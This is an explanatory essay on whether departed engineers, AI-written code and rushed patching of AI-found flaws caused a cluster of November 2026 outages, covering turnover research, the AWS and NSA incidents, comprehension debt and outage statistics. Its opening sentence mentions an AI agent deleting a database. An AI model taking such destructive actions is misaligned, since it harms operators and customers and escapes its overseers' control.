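Most of the evidence that losing experienced engineers causes or prolongs outages comes from general research and earlier failures, because logs record when an AI agent deletes a database but not the advice that a departed engineer would have given.

### What experienced engineers know

A large online service consists of many programs that depend on one another, and the program that shows symptoms is often not the one at fault. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) write in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* that experienced operators know how a system fits together, how it has failed before, and what fixed it. When a failure is familiar, they can check the likely cause directly, while a newcomer has to work out the cause from first principles. Experienced operators can also judge which repairs are risky,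 for example whether a restarted server will cope with the traffic waiting for it.

At the hypothetical ferry company, the engineers might have spent the first 80 minutes of the five-hour repair on a rollback that didn't help, and another 130 finding out that the list of unpaid orders was full. They might then have argued for 30 minutes about whether emptying the list would erase orders that customers had paid for, and taken an hour to empty it. The engineer whom the company laid off in June had emptied the list before, after a different fault. She would have looked there first and known that it was safe to clear, so the repair would have taken little more than the hour needed to empty it.

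Written instructions could have saved much of the same time. Li and colleagues report that Google found a good playbook, a set of steps for a known type of failure, cuts average repair time to about a third. *TSG Suggester* (2026) describes such guides as the difference between a 15-minute repair and a three-hour one, though engineers can lose much of that time looking for the right guide. A company therefore loses less when an experienced engineer who leaves has written good notes.

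Li and colleagues also tested the value of such memory directly by building an LLM-based operator that writes notes after each incident and consults them during the next. Across 11 open-source applications, the notes cut repair time by 52% for faults that recurred. This suggests that knowing a system's past failures helps, apart from general skill. But the figure applies only to recurring faults, and Microsoft's engineers had never dealt with an Exchange Online failure that affected so many customers.

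A study of Microsoft's own incidents gives some idea of how often missing knowledge delays repairs. Satarin (2023), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, summarises research by Ghosh and colleagues on 152 serious incidents in Teams:

| Main obstacle to the repair | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| None | 27.6% |
| Unclear | 27.6% |
| Poor documents or procedures | 10.5% |
| Slow deployment of the fix | 10.5% |
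| Manual work | 9.2% |
| Complex cause | 7.2% |
| Dependence on an outside party | 7.2% |

An experienced engineer could most plausibly have helped in incidents with poor documents or a complex cause, which together make up just under 18% of the total. In about 30% of incidents, according to Satarin, the engineers already knew the cause but were delayed by poor documentation, procedures or manual steps. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, instead attributes 30% of the delay to manual steps, but the categories in the table fit Satarin's account better. The researchers had no category for a missing expert. They also left out about 35% of incidents because the post-incident reports were incomplete, and short-staffed teams may be less likely to finish them.

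### Studies of staff turnover

Studies conflict on whether departures lead to more defects. In 2010 Audris Mockus studied a large software project at the telecommunications company Avaya and found that customers reported more defects in code that people had recently left. New arrivals did no apparent harm, perhaps because they got simple tasks. In *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, Aranda (2011) notes that organisational changes explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, but that its technical complexity mattered more.

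Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser and found the opposite. After they adjusted for how many people shared responsibility for the code, departures were associated with fewer defects. One possible reason is that Chrome's team was growing quickly, while Avaya was outsourcing work and laying people off. In a growing team, a departing engineer usually has colleagues who can take over, but a layoff may remove those colleagues too. Companies cutting staff in 2026 look more like Avaya. Donadelli and colleagues also found more defects in code whose developers had less expertise, so how much the remaining engineers know may matter more than how many leave.

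Foucault, Palyart and colleagues studied five public projects in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* and found lower quality where newcomers had done more of the work, which contradicts Mockus on newcomers. They also discuss theories that turnover helps because dissatisfied people leave and new people bring new knowledge. *Incubation and Beyond* (2025) suggests that established development practices may soften the effect of turnover on code quality in Apache Software Foundation projects.

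These studies measured defects or code quality, not how long outages lasted. An interview study with 27 practitioners and managers at three companies is more relevant to repair. According to *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022), the study found that a temporary absence did as much harm as a permanent departure, because in both cases the expert was missing when an urgent problem arose. The harm may not always be equal, though, since a former employee might still answer the phone.

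### Twitter after its 2022 cuts

Twitter cut its staff much more deeply than any of the companies that had outages in November. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and by his own count the workforce fell from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 in six months. Many people, including former employees, expected the site to collapse within weeks.

Twitter stayed up, but it became less reliable for a time. The monitoring group NetBlocks counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. Some of the trouble came from details that a veteran engineer would know. Musk had a data centre in Sacramento cleared out in a hurry around Christmas 2022, believing that the other sites could take over its work. He later told his biographer Walter Isaacson that nobody had warned him about 70,000 references to Sacramento written directly into the code.

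In March 2023, a small change to the system that lets other programs connect to Twitter broke links and images across the site. The newsletter Platformer reported that only one engineer had been working on the project. Musk blamed brittle code, which his new staff had inherited, so technical debt may have contributed as much to the outage as the layoffs did.

Twitter's experience supports the idea that departures make outages more likely, but it also shows that a large service can survive losing about four-fifths of its staff. It provides little evidence about AI, because ChatGPT came out after the first layoffs, or about Microsoft, where the known spring departures were roughly 1% of the workforce.

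### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a failure in AWS's US-EAST-1 region disrupted many websites and apps. The same day, the cloud consultant Corey Quinn argued in The Register that AWS had lost too many senior engineers. His main evidence was that AWS, judging by its public status page, took 75 minutes to narrow the problem down to its database service, DynamoDB.

In a detailed report, Amazon later explained that two copies of an automated program were updating the record that tells other computers where to find DynamoDB. One copy ran very late and overwrote a new version of the record with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old version as out of date, which left the record empty. This was a latent race condition, a bug that appears only when programs finish in an unlucky order. The report did not mention staffing or identify who or what wrote the program.

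According to the report, engineers identified the faulty record 50 minutes after the trouble began, sooner than the status page suggested, and restored it within another two hours. But by then the system that starts new virtual machines had built up more work than it could handle. Amazon wrote that it had no established procedure for recovering from this. The engineers tried several remedies for nearly two hours before they began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system. Services did not fully recover until the afternoon, more than 14 hours after the start.

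Quinn's argument about slow diagnosis therefore applies to less than an hour of a very long outage. The later search for a remedy is better evidence for him, because an engineer who had seen a similar overload might have limited the incoming work at once. Amazon could have lost such an engineer when it cut about 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, but perhaps nobody at AWS, past or present, had seen a similar overload. Amazon announced another 14,000 job cuts eight days after the outage, too late to have contributed.

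### Comprehension debt

On 13 November, while Microsoft was still restoring email, Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* (2026) used the term "comprehension debt", which software researchers had recently taken up. It means code in use that nobody on the team understands well enough to change or repair safely. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for a closely related problem, the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding. No single engineer understands all of a large system, but the team needs to understand enough of it between them.

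Technical debt is a property of the code, while comprehension debt depends on what people know about it. The badly chosen limit on the ferry company's order list was technical debt, but one engineer knew how the list worked. When the company laid her off, its comprehension debt rose even though the code hadn't changed. If an LLM rewrote the booking program neatly, the technical debt would fall, but the staff might understand even less of the program. A company can therefore build up comprehension debt by losing the people who know its code or by accepting AI-written code that nobody has studied.

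The second way also makes it less useful to look up who wrote a faulty line and ask that person for help, as engineers often do. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), the engineer Sylvain Kalache points out that the recorded author may have asked an LLM for the code and never learned how it works.

Teams can go a long time without noticing that they don't understand their code. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes how this problem stays hidden while the code works and tests pass. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found teams that knowingly put off understanding their code, and some that gave every bug back to an AI and then reran the tests. That may be adequate if the AI can fix the bug, but if the AI fails during an outage, the engineers have to start learning the code while customers wait.

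Heavy use of AI doesn't have to create this debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that a programmer can delegate a great deal and still check, explain and maintain the result, while a single obscure but critical component can create a large debt. AI can also preserve tacit knowledge. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. Some described writing down, for AI tools to use, standards and context that had been only in their heads. Those notes would remain after the developers left. But these are self-reports, and Choudhuri asked what AI had let the developers do that they couldn't do before, which invites favourable answers.

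### What programmers learn when AI helps

Shen and Tamkin (2026) report the best experiment on how AI affects understanding in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. A randomly chosen half was allowed to use an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

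The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of experience, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience.

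How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write the code averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to find their mistakes averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the average without AI. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the higher scores may partly reflect greater curiosity. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to look for this result.

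The experiment supports the worry that programmers can finish a task with AI without learning how their code works. It doesn't test Allen's worry that engineers lose skills they stop using, because Shen and Tamkin measured learning within about an hour and did not check what anyone remembered months later. The AI assistant in the experiment ran on GPT-4o, which was an old model by November 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning even more, because people who use them need to think less about what to ask.

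Most participants in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior developers, thought that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Twelve of 13 reported that juniors now ask AI how to write something or which library to choose, and ask senior colleagues only about project conventions, business rules and architecture. If so, the questions that AI doesn't answer for juniors are the ones that become hardest to answer when a senior engineer leaves.

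### Engineers who handle fewer incidents

Engineers also learn by repairing live systems. Suppose a team of eight has 40 incidents a year, so each engineer leads five. If AI resolves 32 of them, each engineer leads only one, usually one that was too hard for the AI. A discussion covered by InfoQ (2026) called this the "Leftover Principle". Engineers then face the hardest failures with less practice, and may join only after the AI has tried several repairs.

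The worry about losing experienced engineers is much older than LLMs. A speaker in another talk published by InfoQ quoted a classic warning that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Great Circle (2026) says that an engineer who worked on a service last week may notice a small discrepancy that someone relying on AI would miss.

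Alex Palcuie, who keeps Anthropic's services running, told a conference in London that Claude was very good at searching logs but kept confusing correlation with causation, according to a summary on daily.dev. It once mistook a broken cache for a lack of capacity, and it lacked knowledge of systems that had been running for years. Palcuie thinks relying on it too much could weaken engineers' skills. His criticism deserves some weight because his employer sells Claude, but newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

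None of these accounts measures whether teams recover more slowly after they adopt AI. Microsoft had been testing LLMs on incident diagnosis since at least the time of GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues reported that more than 70% of Microsoft's on-call engineers rated the suggestions at least three out of five for usefulness. Engineers at Microsoft could therefore have lost practice at diagnosing incidents, but this doesn't show that those who worked on the November outage had.

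### Whether AI replaced the veterans

Technical.ly's word "replacing" is accurate only if companies lost senior engineers, lost them because of AI, and then used AI to do their work. General employment data fit the first condition poorly. In 2025 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to track employment by age. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up, so if AI was replacing any developers, it appeared to be replacing beginners.

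But these figures count jobs, not knowledge of particular systems. If an engineer spends 20 years on Microsoft's email servers and then moves to a bank, the payroll data would show no loss, although Microsoft would have lost everything she knew about its servers and never wrote down. Steady employment among older developers is good evidence against mass unemployment among them, but weak evidence that companies kept the people who understood their systems.

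US employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for roughly 55,000 of them, or less than 5%, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The count covers every industry and does not separate senior engineers from other staff. It also relies on the reasons employers gave, and some may blame AI to impress investors, while others may avoid mentioning it. When Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the cuts were not really driven by AI, "not right now", though he had predicted in June that AI would shrink the company's office workforce.

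There is less evidence on whether AI did the work afterwards. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but by 2025 it was hiring people for customer service again. Software is different because LLMs write a large share of new code. That replaces some of an experienced engineer's work, but may not replace her memory of how a system failed years earlier.

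Companies can also lose such knowledge when engineers move to other work within the company, which Foucault and colleagues call internal turnover. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) describes an upheaval driven by AI in which Meta forced engineers to label data before a round of layoffs. An engineer who spends her days labelling data no longer keeps up with the system she used to run.

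The best reply to the employment data is Betteridge's point that buyouts appeal most to senior staff. A team of 20 engineers might have five with one year of experience on its system, ten with five years and five with 20 years, for a total of 155 years. If two of the most experienced accept a buyout, the team loses 10% of its people but 26% of its experience. Microsoft's buyout offers might have had this effect on some teams, but nobody has published the service records of the people who accepted.

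The shortage of young developers could matter too, though more slowly. If a company had hired one more graduate in 2023, she would have had three years of experience with its systems by November 2026, and she might have learned from a veteran before the buyout.

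## The rival explanations: rushed patches and coincidence

AI could also have contributed to the November outages by finding security flaws faster than operators could safely fix them. Officials, bank executives and security companies offered this explanation within days. Others attributed most of the timing to chance. Either explanation could be right about a particular outage even if no LLM wrote any of the software that failed.

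### How a security fix can cause an outage

LLMs can now find flaws in old programs that people had missed for years. Attackers have similar tools, so operators that learn of a flaw have to patch it before somebody exploits it. *Six Days in November* (Grech, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has shrunk from about a month to 11 days.

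The number of fixes has grown too. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed a record of about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). These figures exaggerate the extra work, because Microsoft combines many fixes into one update. But a larger update changes more code at once and gives testers more to check.

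Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into essential systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches also change software that many other programs depend on, such as the core of an operating system. A patch can therefore fix a flaw and still break a program that relied on the old behaviour.

The effects of more patches and less testing multiply. If a company installs ten patches a month and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an outage, it should expect one outage about every eight years. If it installs 80 a month and shortens its tests enough to double each patch's risk, it should expect one about every six months.

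Waiting to patch is also risky. Josh Bressers, of the security firm VulnCheck, counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of 1,363 that attackers had exploited, or about 1.4%. To patch those flaws immediately and test the other fixes properly, an operator has to guess which ones attackers will use, and a wrong guess could let an intruder in.

### Who blames the patches

The most influential report, from The Washington Sun, said Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. The newspaper relied on three anonymous people familiar with the private talks. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes people talking about AI that finds flaws, though its headline could give the impression that AI-written code had failed.

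In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner said that botched patches were linked to the NSA's outage and to the "banking outages". *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that some other lawmakers agreed. Some of them may have heard the same briefings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said only that faster patching could possibly cause more frequent outages.

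On 17 November Clayton, the intelligence director, said companies were patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before, according to Deutscher. The next day he broadened his account, telling a House committee that the outages were separate and associated with "maintenance and technical changes", as quoted in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). That wording also covers the FAA's new router and Workday's backup test, neither of which was a security patch. Some of the apparent consensus may come from people using "patching" to mean almost any change to a system.

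Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, blamed a "deluge of patches" for some of the outages. His company sells security products, so he benefits when customers worry about flaws. Banks and officials may also like this explanation, because it presents an outage as a side effect of protecting the public. But there is good evidence that patches were to blame at the NSA.

### PHP2Shell and the NSA outage

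The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of the world's websites, according to Breck-McKye. On 21 October its developers released fixes for two flaws that let attackers run their own code on a web server without logging in. EconoTimes' *PHP Security Flaws Prompt Temporary Shutdowns Across Several Countries* (2026) gives each a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. The same day, the security firm Wiz published a PHP exploit called PHP2Shell and credited AI tools with making it possible. OpenAI said it had helped researchers discover the vulnerability, according to Combs's *PHP security issues* (2026).

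Operators had good reason to hurry. Amazon traced an attempted attack to 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that by 28 October attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. The NSA (2026) issued an advisory in October recommending the patches. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) described mass patching worldwide. Public agencies and companies in several countries took services offline while they patched, and operators in Australia and Brazil confirmed doing so.

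Less than four weeks after the fixes came out, the NSA's network failed. Clayton said in a television interview that patching had caused some systems "to not come back up" as expected. Multiple sources gave a similar account in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, and a source told Matishak that Clayton's comments were correct. According to *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026), the agency's statement mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the disruption lasted three days and also reached the agency's site in Georgia.

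Clayton did not explain why the systems failed to come back, but such failures have several common causes. An engineer may have changed a program's settings while it was running and never saved them, so the program loads the wrong ones when a patch forces it to restart. A patch may also require a newer version of PHP than an old program can use.

The case is strong evidence that a patch triggered an outage, but weaker evidence that haste caused it. The fixes had been available for 27 days, and the NSA described the maintenance as scheduled. But one source said the network had been unstable for weeks, which would fit a patching effort that began soon after 21 October.

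The NSA case gives little support to the claim that AI-written code caused the outages. The PHP flaws were more than ten years old, so people almost certainly introduced them. An LLM could have helped write the fixes, but many organisations installed them, and a badly broken patch would probably have caused similar failures elsewhere. The fault more likely lay in how the NSA's own systems responded. Nobody has disclosed how old those systems were, or whether the engineers who knew how to restart them had left.

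### Whether patches caused the other outages

On 18 November Hochstein noted that the NSA's outage was the only one on his list that reporters had explicitly tied to security patches. By early December it was still the only one that a named official had blamed on patches to a named piece of software.

However, the evidence about banks had become stronger. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported on 24 November that Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, blamed real-time AI cybersecurity patching for recent glitches. His bank had an outage in the same week as Chase but was not on Hochstein's list. Moynihan is a better source on his own bank than on Chase, which blamed a software bug and did not mention a patch. A patch could have introduced that bug or exposed an older one, so the two accounts may be compatible.

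Microsoft's case is less clear. Neither Microsoft, in its public accounts, nor Deutscher has described the company's faulty July update as a security patch. The November rush to release patches cannot explain a defect that dates from July, and nobody has reported a similar rush in July.

Grech writes that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, blamed the outage on the rush to patch flaws found by AI, and said the company had applied at least three critical patches in one day. Grech thinks this conflicts with Microsoft's denial that the outage was related to "cyber or AI / agents". Both statements could be true if the maintenance that reduced Microsoft's capacity on 12 November was patching, since servers usually stop handling traffic while they restart. Patching would then be one of the three conditions that together triggered the July defect. But Microsoft called the work only "planned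 maintenance" in its final report, and had earlier mentioned a network capacity upgrade.

Apple's internal update might have contained security fixes, though Apple did not say so. The FAA and Workday cases don't fit the patching explanation. The other four operators have not stated a cause. Overall, patching is well supported as a cause at one of the ten organisations, plausible at perhaps three and unlikely at two.

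### Patching with fewer experienced engineers

Rushed patches and the loss of experienced engineers can both contribute to the same outage. John Cosgrove, who runs a firm that advises companies on security and resilience, told Reuters that banks had used AI to cut costs in the short term and had built up a "technical deficit". He thought this might not have been a problem if AI had not then brought more changes than the banks could handle. At the hypothetical ferry company, a patch triggered the crash, and the repair took longer because the company had laid off one engineer.

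The number of staff is a poor measure of this risk, because a bank can add people and still have fewer who understand the systems they are changing. In October, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 internal staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. A new contractor can install a patch but probably doesn't know how a 20-year-old payment system behaves after a restart.

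There is little direct evidence of the combination in November. Grech mentions roughly 4,800 job cuts at Microsoft in 2026 but does not connect any of them to the failed servers. Representative James Walkinshaw pointed to deep cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA advises other organisations and did not run any of the systems that failed, so its cuts could at most have reduced the help available to those organisations.

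Patches could also contain AI-written code, since a company with hundreds of flaws to fix has a strong reason to let an LLM write some of the fixes. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a fix sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. This resembles the careless code review that Tim Allen admitted to. If such a patch caused one of the outages, the patch explanation and the claim about AI-written code would both be true of that outage, but no operator has reported such a case.

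### The chance of seven outages in a week

Grech calls coincidence "a decision not to look". Coincidence can't explain why any one system failed, but whether several failures in six days need a common cause depends on how often such failures normally happen.

Independent events cluster more than people expect. If they happen at a steady average rate of *r* a week, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *k* events in one week as *r*<sup>*k*</sup>*e*<sup>−*r*</sup>/*k*!, where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Seven of the ten November failures would probably have made national news in a calm week: those at Microsoft, the FAA, Workday, United, Chase, the NSA and Apple.

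If newsworthy outages average two a week, the chance of seven or more in a given week is about 0.45%, or one week in 220. The chance of a full year without such a week is 0.9955^52, or about 79%, which leaves a 21% chance of at least one. The table gives the results for three illustrative rates.

| Average a week | 7 or more in a given week | In at least one of 52 calendar weeks | In any seven-day period of a year |
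|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.4% | about 2% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 21% | about 59% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 83% | about 99% |

The last column uses a standard approximation for a period that can start at any moment. It is the fairest comparison because the seven outages ran from a Thursday to the following Tuesday, with three in one calendar week and four in the next. Counting by calendar week would split the cluster that people noticed.

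Senator Hawley therefore exaggerated how unlikely such a coincidence would be. Even with only one newsworthy outage a week, a cluster like this should occur about once every 45 years. With three a week, a year without such a cluster would be surprising.

### Which outages people count

The answer therefore depends mostly on what counts as newsworthy. Downdetector typically shows problems at 16 US services a day, or more than 100 a week, so a journalist who counted all of them would find a cluster every week. Failures that affect millions of people may average well below one a week.

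People also count more outages once they are alarmed. Suppose that every week two large failures make the news and five smaller ones go unreported. After two frightening days, reporters start covering the smaller ones too, and the count rises from two to seven even though no more systems have failed than usual. Something like this probably happened in November, when a minor AWS incident got more attention than the two larger ones AWS had before the Microsoft outage.

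Selective counting can't explain the two largest failures, which would have been major news in any week. Grech counts only three nationwide ground stops in American history, including the one on 11 September 2001. Yet the November ground stop began little more than a day after Exchange Online's worst outage.

That is less unlikely than it sounds, because many other pairs of failures would have seemed just as striking. Suppose 50 organisations each have a failure about once a decade that dominates the news. That would be five a year on average. After each one, the chance of another within two days would be about 2.7%, so a close pair should occur about once every seven years.

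### Whether outages are becoming more frequent

The Control Plane's tracker of cloud outages, which Woodruff cited, offers some evidence of a rise. It lists 19 outages for 2026, compared with an earlier average of about seven a year. At that earlier rate, a total of 19 or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand years, so the increase is probably real unless the tracker has become more complete. The tracker does not cover banks, airlines or government networks, so it can't provide a weekly rate for the kinds of failure that made up most of the November list.

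Even a modest rise in the outage rate makes clusters much more likely. In the table, an increase from one outage a week to two raises the chance of seven within seven days from about 2% to 59%. This could reconcile Clayton's statement to Congress that the outages were unrelated with Walkinshaw's reply that they were "not coincidences". Each system could have failed for its own reasons, in a year when hurried patching made failures more common everywhere.

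Grech proposes something similar. He notes that Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase were among the first partners in Project Glasswing, which from April gave companies access to an unreleased Anthropic model that finds software flaws. He suggests that they and many others then had to make far more changes than usual in the same months. In the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, by contrast, one faulty security update grounded airlines and disrupted hospitals within hours. No such shared update has come to light for the November outages.

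But the same calculation applies to anything that makes outages more common, including AI-written code, layoffs and ageing equipment. A cluster of outages is some evidence that the rate has risen, but it doesn't show what raised it.

The dates slightly support the patching explanation. Microsoft publishes its main monthly update on the second Tuesday of the month, which fell on 10 November, two days before its email service failed. However, no operator has blamed that update, and October's update fixed even more flaws without causing comparable public alarm.

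Later data could better separate these explanations. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he hopes the discovery and patching of flaws will peak and then decline as companies repair the underlying problems. If patches were the main reason for any rise in outages, outages should become rarer once patching slows, even as companies release more AI-written code. If outages keep increasing after patching slows, AI-written code and the loss of experienced engineers will be more plausible causes.
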